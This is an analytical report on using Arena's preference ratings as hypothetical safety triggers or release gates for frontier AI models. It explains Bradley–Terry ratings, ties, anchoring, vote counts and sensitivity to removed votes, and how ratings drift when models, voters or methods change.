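# Pairwise preference leaderboards as capability or release thresholds for frontier AI models

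## What preference leaderboards are and what a threshold has to do

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by how often people choose their answers over other models' answers. The best known is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to calculate a numerical rating for each model.

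Governments and AI developers need a way to tell when a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Preference ratings could be a candidate because they are public, recent and comparable across companies, and they tend to rise as models improve. No law or published company framework is known to use them for this purpose, so any such rule is hypothetical for now, but existing leaderboard data show how one would behave.

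### One battle, from prompt to rating

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes a "battle", in which a user enters a request and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The user can send follow-up messages to the same pair before picking an answer or declaring a tie. The site then reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for the next request. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast without seeing the names count towards the ranking, which excludes side-by-side comparisons of models the user has chosen by name.

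Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), guarantees that every battle includes at least one publicly available model and that at least a fifth of battles involve only such models. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often, in which case it reweights the votes to compensate.

Some votes now come from direct chats, in which a user talks to one model. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10 per cent of these chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes began to count on 12 May, and that their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding.

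Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. It computes the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that fits all ratings at once so that the differences between them predict which model wins. A rating of 1500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ratings. Arena publishes each rating with a margin of uncertainty, the number of votes and a "rank spread", which is the range of places the model could hold given that margin.

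The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under LMSYS, a research collective that also worked on the Vicuna language model. It moved to its own website in September 2024, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave greater independence as one reason. In 2025 the project became a company, LMArena, and raised $100 million in seed funding. LMArena (2026) announced a further $150 million on 6 January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and the company renamed itself Arena later that month.

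Arena's text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). The company also runs leaderboards for images, video, web development and search, and it claims more than 82 million votes across the whole platform (Arena, 2026).

### Triggers, release gates and two kinds of error

AI companies already use thresholds to manage severe risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, describes them as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a developer should do more. Setting them early matters because safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build, and because a company that has made no commitments will tend to decide case by case as a launch date approaches.

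A trigger is a result that obliges a developer to add safeguards or assess a model further. A release gate is a result that a model must meet before its developer releases it. Both are fixed in advance. A high preference rating would create new duties if it were used as a trigger, but would permit release if it were used as a gate. A popular but dangerous model would pass a gate that required only that users prefer it to the company's previous model.

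Any threshold can fail in two ways. A missed trigger occurs when a model that needs safeguards does not cross the threshold. The model is then released without them, and if the developer has published the weights (the files that make up the model), it cannot recall the copies. A false trigger occurs when a model crosses the threshold but does not need safeguards, which usually leads to delay, testing costs and a worse product for users.

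The threshold should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false trigger. Let *p* be the probability that a model needs safeguards, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false trigger. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*). If the loss from a miss is 99 times the loss from a false trigger, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 1 per cent.

Nobody knows *M* accurately for, say, help with a biological weapon. *F* depends on what the trigger demands, since a week of extra testing is a much smaller burden than withholding a product. The threshold also can't be set too low. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a poor proxy can send evaluators many harmless models, which leaves less time for the dangerous ones. An imprecise measure might still work as a first filter that leads only to further tests, but it would be a bad basis for the final decision.

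### What current rules use instead

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort existing proposals by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used in training. This number is easy to check early but is a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only as an initial filter. A capability threshold is based on something the model can do, and they see it as a possible key trigger for safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider it the best measure in principle, but too unreliable for now to decide cases by itself.

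Developers have mostly based their thresholds on capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of the twelve companies that had published them by December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common dangers in the policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy has a similar threshold for people with basic technical training, and neither requires an assessor to know how much people like the model's writing.

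METR quotes the general description of thresholds from each of the nine companies, and none includes a preference rating. The policies of xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, would be the most likely to include one, because METR notes that both rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. This doesn't rule out the use of preference ratings as thresholds, because METR's comparison consists of excerpts, companies revise their policies, and a developer may apply internal release criteria that it never publishes.

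The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and it places stricter duties on the model's provider. The European Commission can also designate models under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations" of what the model can do. A preference rating could perhaps count as evidence under that last criterion, but the annex sets no minimum score.

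The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is even more restrictive. METR quotes it as requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and allowing them to add other suitable metrics. A leaderboard rating could therefore supplement such a tier but not replace it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds.

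The argument for trying a rating anyway is that compute is a weak threshold, while a rating at least reflects what a finished model does. Better algorithms let developers build capable systems with less compute, so a small but capable model can fall below a compute threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes.

### Three hypothetical rules

A rating could become a trigger in several ways, and three simple versions cover most of the ground:

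- **Score rule:** a developer must add safeguards to any model with a text rating of 1500 or more.
- **Rank rule:** a developer must add safeguards to any model in the top three.
- **Reference rule:** a developer must add safeguards to any model that beats a named earlier model whose dangers experts have already assessed.

The reference rule needs a specific model to serve as the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 in its "High" setting, which increases its reasoning effort, is a convenient stand-in because it had more votes than any other entry in the top ten in late November. The October ratings come from IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), one of the Chinese technology news site's weekly summaries of Arena's boards. The November ratings come directly from Arena.

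| Rule | 12–18 October 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score rule | 6 models | 10 models |
| Rank rule | Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 level with Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, and Gemini 4 Neon level with Muse Wonder |
| Reference rule | 2 models, with Claude Fable 5 level | 6 models |

Even over this short period, the rank rule would have changed developers' obligations when their models' ratings had not changed. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1507 on both dates, but it ranked second in October, which would have obliged Anthropic to add safeguards, and fifth in November, which would have removed the obligation. Meta would also have been released from the obligation within a single week. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 9–15 November listed its Muse Wonder third at 1511, and IT之家's next summary listed it fourth at the same rating because Google's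 Gemini 4 Neon had entered at 1513. The rule also always covers three models, or a few more when there are ties, however weak or dangerous the models on the leaderboard are.

A different problem with the score rule is that one model can score both above and below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice on the November board, at 1503 in the High setting and at 1496 without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 is split in the same way. Somebody would have to decide whether the duty applies to a model or to a setting that a user can change.

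The reference rule has to define what counts as beating the reference model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were tied in October, and Fable 5 led by one point in November. The rule would need a minimum margin, and the size of that margin would affect how many dangerous models it misses.

### What a threshold needs

A threshold should mean the same thing from year to year. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer can apply that limit to a new aircraft without knowing what other aircraft are on the market. A preference rating depends on the other models in the comparison and on how the scale is set, so a rating of 1500 could correspond to a different level of ability next year.

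The measure also has to be relevant to the danger. Arena introduces its text board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", but skill at everyday chat is poor evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as those involving pathogens. Even within one family, a later model can score lower. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for 23–29 November puts Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May with an emphasis on coding and multi-step reasoning, at 1482. That is 21 points below Claude Opus 4.6, so the reference rule would have required nothing for the later model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came sixth for web development in the same summary, yet no OpenAI model was among the top fifteen for text on 22 November.

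Precision is easier to check, and it is lowest when a model is new, which is when a regulator has to decide about it. In that late November summary, Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error of 3 points either way after 84,109 votes, while Gemini 4 Carbon, the newest leader, had a margin of 10 points after 4,255. Three of the ten models at or above 1500 had margins that extended below 1500.

A trigger for safeguards at launch is of little use if the result comes after launch. Arena's policy limits the public leaderboard to models that people can already use, except that a developer may offer a model on Arena first if it promises full public access within two weeks of the score. Arena also tests unreleased models under code names but gives those results to the developer privately. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold would need a result even earlier, because it requires safeguards during development.

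Finally, interested parties should not be able to move the result. Arena earns its revenue from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses, and LMArena's January announcement named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. These ties do not show that Arena favours anyone, and it publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check. The bigger worry is that developers would hold their scores down. They now want high ratings, but a rule that took effect at 1500 would give a company with a model near that score a reason to aim for 1495. The company could try to do this through the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer its model gives, because Arena's policy lets the company choose it.

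## How votes become a rating

The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A model is expected to win 50 per cent of comparisons against an opponent with the same rating, 64 per cent with a 100-point lead, and 91 per cent with a 400-point lead. Setting 400 points equal to odds of ten to one is a convention from chess.

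Leading models are much closer together than that. For 12–18 October 2026, IT之家 listed Gemini 4 Argon first at 1525 and Claude Opus 4.6, at its High setting, at 1504. The exponent is −21/400, or −0.0525, which gives Gemini a predicted win rate of 1/(1 + 0.886), or 53 per cent. A rule that placed duties on Google but not on Anthropic because of this gap would be based on about six more wins than losses in every hundred battles.

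### Why the order of battles mattered

The formula goes from ratings to results, but a leaderboard starts with the results and has to find the ratings. Arena at first used the Elo update, a method that Arpad Elo developed for chess players. After every battle, A's rating changes as follows:

*R*′<sub>A</sub> = *R*<sub>A</sub> + *K*(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the win probability that the formula gave A before the battle. The rating therefore changes very little after an expected win and a lot after an upset. *K* scales these changes. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives its usual values in chess as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

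Suppose two models both start at 1000 and *K* is 32. A wins the first ten battles and B wins the next ten. Each has won ten, yet B finishes about 130 points ahead, which would predict that B wins 68 per cent of future battles. If B's ten wins had come first, A would have finished about 130 points ahead instead. The later wins count for more because the first few are upsets against a model that has already built up a higher rating.

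Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, which is reasonable for chess players, who improve and decline. A language model usually stays the same from one battle to the next, so the order of the votes contains no information about its quality. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post, describes a demonstration from Chatbot Arena in which the ratings shifted substantially when the same battles were processed in reverse.

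Boubdir and colleagues used simulated votes to measure how the order of votes affects Elo ratings. They generated 1,000 results between two models, reshuffled them into as many as 10,000 orders, and applied the Elo update to each. When the better model had at least a 60 per cent chance of winning, the ratings were stable. When its chance was close to 50 per cent, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering did not reliably show which model was better. Averaging over at least 100 orderings removed most of the instability. They found a similar pattern in human votes on open models, where ratings were consistent for a pair of Flan models with a 64–36 record but volatile for a pair of Dolly models at 51–49.

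Averaging doesn't remove the influence of *K*, however. In one of their simulations, model B had a 51 per cent chance of beating model C. The average over 100 orderings put C 19 points ahead when *K* was 1, but B 8 points ahead when *K* was 16. The top models on Arena are mostly within a few points of each other, where Elo updates are least reliable.

Arena's first remedy was also to shuffle the battles, 1,000 times, and average the results. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), this gave stable ratings but margins of error that were too wide, because they still included variation from the order of the battles. In December 2023 LMSYS announced a move to the Bradley–Terry model.

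### The Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same win-probability formula as Elo but considers all the battles at once. It finds the set of ratings under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. In practice, a computer maximises the logarithm of that probability:

log *L* = Σ [*y* log *P* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*)]

The sum runs over every battle. *P* is the predicted probability that the first model wins, and *y* is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The order of the battles doesn't change the sum, so it doesn't affect the ratings.

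With only two models, the solution can be calculated by hand. If A has *w* wins and *l* losses, the best estimate of its lead is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*w*/*l*). Ten wins and ten losses, in any order, give a lead of zero. Fifty-three wins and 47 losses give 21 points, the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 4.6 in October. With hundreds of models, the computer has to solve for all the ratings together, because a win over B is worth more if B has beaten strong opponents.

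LMSYS gave two reasons why Bradley–Terry ratings suit language models better than Elo updates do. It has the full history of every battle, so it doesn't need a method that works one game at a time, and most models do not change. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the platform, adds that Bradley–Terry ratings are better for statistical estimation. LMSYS found that the average ratings were very similar under both methods and the rankings almost the same, and that the main improvement was in the margins of error. Many people still call the ratings Elo scores, and IT之家 does so in its weekly summaries.

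Companies can change a model on their own servers without notice, so the assumption that models do not change is not always true. LMSYS had combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4, and it separated them when it adopted the new method. A regulator would have to require the same separation, because a rating that mixed votes on two versions would not accurately describe either.

### What happens to ties

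The original Bradley–Terry model has only wins and losses, but Arena's voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) describes the same rule in whole numbers: a win counts as two wins, a loss as two losses, and a tie as one of each.

How ties are counted can greatly affect the rating gap between two models. Suppose A wins 30 battles out of 100, B wins 20, and voters declare 50 ties. With half credit for ties, A scores 55 out of 100, which gives it a 35-point rating lead. Huang and colleagues mention that Arena's developers have suggested dropping ties instead. A would then have won 30 battles out of 50, and its lead would be 70 points. With the same votes, a rule that required a 50-point lead over a reference model would apply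 only if ties were dropped.

Gemini's predicted 53 per cent against Claude is therefore the share of wins plus half the share of ties, so the proportion of voters who actively prefer Gemini could be well under half.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises the standard method because it does not account for ties, which make up a notable portion of human judgements. Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model can predict ties directly. One common version adds a margin by which one answer must beat the other to win, and estimates that margin from the votes. This version describes voters' behaviour better but would change what a given number of points means, so a legal threshold would have to specify which version of the model it used.

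However ties are treated, the ratings cannot measure absolute quality. If the calculation counts "both are bad" as a tie, a tie between two useless answers has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two excellent ones. That is acceptable on a site that helps people choose between models, but a safety threshold is meant to detect when models become able to do something dangerous. Several competing models could gain that ability at once without changing the gaps between their ratings.

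### Why 1500 means nothing without an anchor

If Arena added 100 points to every rating, the difference *R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub> would stay the same for every pair, and so would every predicted win rate. Votes therefore determine only the gaps between ratings, however many votes there are, and Arena has to choose the overall level separately.

Arena does this by fixing the rating of one model, the anchor, at a chosen value. In Huang and colleagues' description, the anchor is Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fixed at 1,114, an open model that Mistral released in 2023. A model rated 1,500 is therefore 386 points above Mixtral and has a predicted win rate of 90 per cent against it. If Arena had fixed Mixtral at 1,014 instead, a model now at 1,500 would be rated 1,400, and the hypothetical score rule would not apply to it.

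Under that anchor, the score rule would require safeguards for any model that people prefer to a 2023 chatbot about nine times in ten. That is much less impressive than a score of 1500 sounds, and it is hard to see why a model would become dangerous at that point. The rule would also have to name its anchor and the anchor's value, because otherwise Arena could change which models are covered by moving the scale.

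The rank rule and the reference rule do not have this weakness, because adding a constant to every rating changes neither the order of the models nor the differences between their ratings.

### How many votes a given precision requires

When two models of nearly equal quality meet in *n* battles that all have a winner, the observed win rate will differ from the true one by chance. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), or 0.5/√*n*. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 0.98/√*n*.

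The next step is to convert this into rating points. The lead that corresponds to a win rate *p* is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the slope of that curve is 400/(ln 10 × *p*(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.5 the slope is about 695, so each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. Multiplying 0.98/√*n* by 695 gives the margin of error:

margin ≈ 681/√*n* points

A margin of 10 points either way therefore needs about 4,600 decisive votes. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes, so a margin of 5 points needs about 18,500. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model, the margin is about 22 points.

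The margins in IT之家's October summary are close to these figures:

| Model | Rating | Votes | 681/√*n* | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1525 | 4,892 | 9.7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 | 6,272 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1501 | 13,063 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 | 40,026 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1504 | 79,415 | 2.4 | 3 |

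The formula is unlikely to match the published margins exactly, because it applies to two models that meet only each other, while a published rating combines battles against many opponents. Ties narrow the margin by reducing the random variation in a model's results, but one-sided battles and reweighting widen it. For the models with the most votes, the published margins are wider than the formula predicts, so extra votes seem to add slightly less precision than expected.

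These margins are small enough to separate Gemini 4 Argon, in first place, from Claude Opus 4.6, in third. If the errors in the two ratings are roughly independent, the margin on the gap between them is √(9² + 3²), or about 9.5 points. The gap of 21 points is more than twice that, so Gemini's lead is probably real, and its true win rate against Opus 4.6 is between about 52 and 54 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, in second place, led Opus 4.6 by 3 points, with a margin of about 8.5, so its lead could be due to chance. Two models would need about 51,500 decisive battles against each other to reduce the margin to 3 points.

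Choosing the pairs more carefully would only slightly reduce the number of votes needed. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that picks the pair of models that will reduce uncertainty most. It needed 16,400 votes to estimate the ratings to a fixed precision, compared with 17,200 for random pairing.

Arena's developers chose to calculate its margins of error with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula describes voters' choices imperfectly. The code that LMArena later published also calculates the intervals directly from a formula. In simulations with known true ratings, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. But they account only for chance variation between one sample of votes and another, not for changes in who votes or what those people ask.

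A 95 per cent interval will also miss the true rating about one time in twenty, which is about 21 models on a board of 427. Chiang and colleagues point out that a ranking depends on every rating at once, so it strictly requires wider intervals that are likely to contain all the true ratings together. A regulator who applied a threshold to the whole board would face the same problem.

### How removing two votes changed first place

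Confidence intervals describe how ratings might vary if Arena drew another random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues instead investigated whether the top of a ranking depends on a few particular votes in the existing sample.

There are too many possible subsets of votes to test each one. The method therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the data, then examines pairs of models on either side of a cut-off, such as first and second place, starting with the closest pair. It estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between the two models. It then deletes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and refits the model to the remaining votes to check whether the order has changed. Every reported reversal has passed this check, but the method can miss some reversals. It takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

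Removing two of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change which model ranked first. GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, two versions of the same OpenAI model, swapped places. In each deleted vote, one of them had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th) in the other. Removing a third vote changed the top five.

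Other datasets took more votes to change:

| Dataset | Total votes | Removed to change first place | Removed to change the set tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

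The last column uses a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. This usually makes the result more robust, but 29 votes is still only about one in 2,000. The Search Arena result is less robust under this ranking, probably because adding any model to the tied group counts as a change, even if the leader stays the same.

MT-bench was by far the most robust of the AI leaderboards, since changing first place required removing 2.7 per cent of its human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. That may be part of the explanation, but MT-bench also includes only six models, and the two that swapped places, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies. A larger gap between the leaders would make any ranking harder to overturn. Basketball supports this reading, because it shows that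 a ranking can be fragile even when no voters are involved. Removing 17 games from a dataset of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that some of the influential voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. She argues that such mistakes should not decide which model comes first. This is fair, but the word "fragile" in the headline is easy to misread, because the study deliberately looked for the votes whose removal would do the most damage. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader kept first place in 77 per cent of trials, rising to 97 per cent when they removed only 0.1 per cent. On every other dataset, removing 1 per cent at random never changed the leader.

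The result also has very little bearing on large gaps. An upset affects ratings more than an expected result does because the fit responds to the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. If a model had 5,000 battles against evenly matched opponents, plus one loss to an opponent it should beat nine times in ten, deleting that loss would raise its rating by about an eighth of a point. Two such votes could reverse a lead of about a quarter of a point but would have no noticeable effect on Gemini's 21-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6. The study therefore shows that near-ties, which are common at the top of Arena, are unstable.

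### What this means for a rank rule and a score rule

The order of two almost identical models hardly matters to somebody choosing a chatbot, but under a rule based on rank, even the smallest gap between them can decide whether a legal duty applies.

The rank spread beside each rating runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. According to Arena, the best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

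On the rounded October figures, Gemini 4 Argon was clearly first, while Claude Opus 5.5 could have been anywhere from second to ninth, or lower. Nine of the ten leading models had a best possible rank of third or better, so a rule covering the top three could reasonably have applied to any of them. A cautious regulator could use the best possible rank and cover all nine, which would reduce the risk of missing a model that belongs in the top three. But the number of models covered would then depend on how many votes each had received, and a new model with a wide margin of error would be more likely to be covered than an equally good one with a narrow margin.

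Narrower leaderboards make this worse. Coding skill is more relevant to cyberattacks than general conversation is, so a regulator might prefer Arena's coding board. IT之家's October summary lists Gemini 4 Argon first for coding at 1562, plus or minus 17 points, after only 1,233 votes. Its interval overlaps with those of all the other models in the top ten and of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro in eleventh place, so Gemini could have been eleventh or lower.

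The score rule is less sensitive to individual votes. Removing a handful would shift a well-tested model's score by a fraction of a point, which matters only if the score is almost exactly 1500. Sampling error is a bigger concern. Of the six models that the rule would have covered in October, only three had intervals entirely at or above 1500. If the rule had required only the top of the interval to reach 1500, it would have covered at least nine.

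The choice between these versions should depend on how bad each error is. Suppose, generously, that a model needs safeguards once its true rating reaches 1500. If failing to apply needed safeguards is 99 times as bad as applying them unnecessarily, the ratio used earlier, the developer should act whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the true rating is that high. For a model with a margin of 3 points, this means acting at a published rating of about 1496. For a new model with 1,000 votes and a margin of 22 points, it means acting at about 1474, which is below the rating of the model in thirtieth place in October. The effective threshold would then rise as more people voted, so a developer could have to apply safeguards at launch and be allowed to drop them a few weeks later, although the model had not changed.

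## Why a rating changes when the model does not

More votes narrow the margin of error around a rating, but the rating can still change. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues listed GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 after 7,007 votes. By 29 March 2024 the same version was rated 1252, according to figures in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a discussion between the Hugging Face user eduagarcia and the leaderboard's maintainers. The margin of error in December was about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 35-point rise.

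Such drift has four main causes: the anchor moves, Arena revises its method, a developer alters a model without renaming it, or the mix of voters and requests changes. It is hard to say which of these changed GPT-4 Turbo's rating, because the number of battles also grew from about 130,000 to 511,252 between the two dates.

### A worse anchor raises every other model

Suppose a model is rated 1490, 376 points above Mixtral, the anchor at 1114. The company that hosts Mixtral then switches to a cheaper, compressed copy, which voters' choices place 15 points below the original. The model now leads Mixtral by 391 points. Because Arena still holds Mixtral at 1114, the model's rating rises to 1505, and the score rule applies to it. Its predicted win rate against Mixtral has risen only from 89.7 to 90.5 per cent, and its win rates against all other models have not changed.

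Every other model on the board would gain 15 points too. In IT之家's table for 12–18 October 2026, six models were at or above 1500, Kimi K3 was sixteenth at 1488 and Qwen 3.8 Max was twenty-second at 1483. A 15-point rise would have made between 16 and 21 models subject to the rule. If Mixtral had improved by 15 points instead, only Gemini 4 Argon would have remained subject to it.

The shift would probably be gradual, because the fit also includes Mixtral's earlier battles. If a third of its battles came after the change, the other ratings would rise by roughly 5 points. Arena could protect the anchor's record by keeping Mixtral out of new battles, but later models would then be compared with it only indirectly, through other models.

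LMArena (2025) argues that fixing Mixtral's score at 1114 makes ratings comparable over time. That is true only if Mixtral's answers stay the same and voters keep judging them in the same way. Voters used to better models may become harsher towards a 2023 chatbot, which would raise the rating of every current model. The anchor has also changed, since an earlier version of the ranking code fixed Llama-13B at 800. The value 1114 was probably Mixtral's rating when it became the anchor, which would have avoided a visible jump in ratings.

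### What Arena has revised

Arena has recorded changes to its method since 14 July 2025. These are the main ones that affect text ratings:

| Date | Revision | Effect that Arena reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that ask a model to identify itself | The filters remove about 10 per cent and less than 4 per cent of votes |
| 23 July 2025 | More weight for battles between rarely seen models, and a new formula for margins | Wider margins and more ties |
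| 17 September 2025 | Removal of votes from users with abnormal voting patterns | No figure |
| 16 October 2025 | Narrower definition of a coding prompt, applied to old votes as well | A smaller coding category |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes | "Minimal adjustments" to rankings, with larger changes possible where votes are few |
| 12 May 2026 | Inclusion of battles that begin in direct chats | Scores may "shift slightly" |

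None of these entries gives the shift in rating points. A slight shift doesn't matter to most readers of a leaderboard, but it could matter if a threshold were set at 1500, because nine of the ten leading models in October were within 7 points of that rating.

The May revision may also have spread the ratings further apart. It added votes from battles that begin in direct chats, where Arena counts only votes for one answer over the other. Leaving out ties widens the gaps between models, so the added votes would tend to push strong models further above Mixtral. Arena does not report whether this happened.

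Style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, was probably a bigger change. LMSYS (2024) introduced it on 28 August 2024 as an alternative view of the leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini ranked lower in that view and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher, although the votes and the models were the same. In early 2025 the public table still listed style-controlled ranks in a separate column, where Grok 3 ranked third instead of first.

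Arena had made style control the default by 26 August 2025, when it announced that its search board would be an exception and use ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings. The changelog does not record the switch, which probably took place before the log began in July. If a regulator had adopted a score threshold in early 2025, this change alone would have moved some models above it and others below it.

Software settings also have a small effect. The maintainer who replied to eduagarcia found that the published ratings differed from eduagarcia's because the software had stopped searching for the best fit slightly too early. A stricter stopping rule lowered GPT-4 Turbo's rating from 1251.88 to 1251.44. That difference would matter only for a model almost exactly on the threshold, but a legal rule would need to specify how to round a rating such as 1499.6.

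### Models that change behind the same name

OpenAI's GPT-4 service switched automatically from its March version to its June version on 27 June 2023. When Chiang and colleagues separated the votes on the two versions, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. They suggested that the gap might exist because Arena's users had changed since July, because the March version had never been compared with later models, or because people simply preferred it.

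They put the March version back online to test whether people preferred it. Its win rates held up over 1,000 new votes, which supports that idea, although 1,000 votes leave a margin of about 22 points. An update does not always have such a large effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating moved only from 1106 to 1112 after a similar version change.

If Arena pools the votes for both versions, an update changes the rating slowly. The pooled rating is roughly the average of the two versions' ratings, weighted by the number of battles each has had. Suppose a developer improves a model from 1490 to 1539, a gain as large as the gap between the two GPT-4 versions, and keeps the name. The published rating reaches 1500 once about a fifth of the battles involve the new version. A model with 4,892 votes, as Gemini 4 Argon had in October, would reach 1500 after about 1,250 more battles. One with 79,415 votes, as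 Claude Opus 4.6 had, would need about 20,000, so the trigger would be slowest for the models with the most votes.

Arena tries to keep versions apart by adding dates to reused names, as in "gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210". This works only when Arena knows that a model has changed, and it can also rename models later. On 2 March 2026 it gave the name "grok-imagine-image" to the newest version of xAI's image generator and added a date to the older version's name. On 12 July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, but dropping the earlier votes would make sense if they were for a different version or configuration.

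The same model can also perform differently on another company's servers. In September 2025 Arena listed copies of the image model Seedream 4 separately because they were hosted differently. A rule that named only "Seedream 4" would have left unclear which rating counted.

### Changes in voters and requests

LMArena examined votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, a period during which it launched a new interface, on 27 May. Coding requests and hard requests became more common. The new interface let users continue a conversation after voting. Two newly chosen models then responded, both with the winning answer as context. About 30 per cent of the votes in the new interface came from these later rounds.

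Counting the later rounds lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answers also came from Gemini, so part of their drop seems to have come from continuing other models' conversations. A change in the website had altered their ratings even though the models had not changed. Arena found a similar advantage for models from the same company in its direct-chat battles and has corrected for it there since May 2026.

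New products can also change the requests. In August 2025 Google's image generator, nicknamed "nano-banana", attracted so many visitors that requests for pictures began appearing on boards where the models could not produce them. Arena filtered these requests out of the vision ratings on 2 September and out of the text ratings on 8 September.

The October table gives a rough estimate of how much the mix of requests affects ratings. Kimi K3 was 37 points behind Gemini 4 Argon overall but only 22 behind on coding, which accounted for about a quarter of Kimi's votes, so its deficit on other requests must have been about 42 points. If coding had made up half of all requests, the overall gap would have been about 32 points, and Kimi would have gained 5 points on Gemini without improving. The estimate is imprecise because Gemini's coding rating had a margin of error of 17 points.

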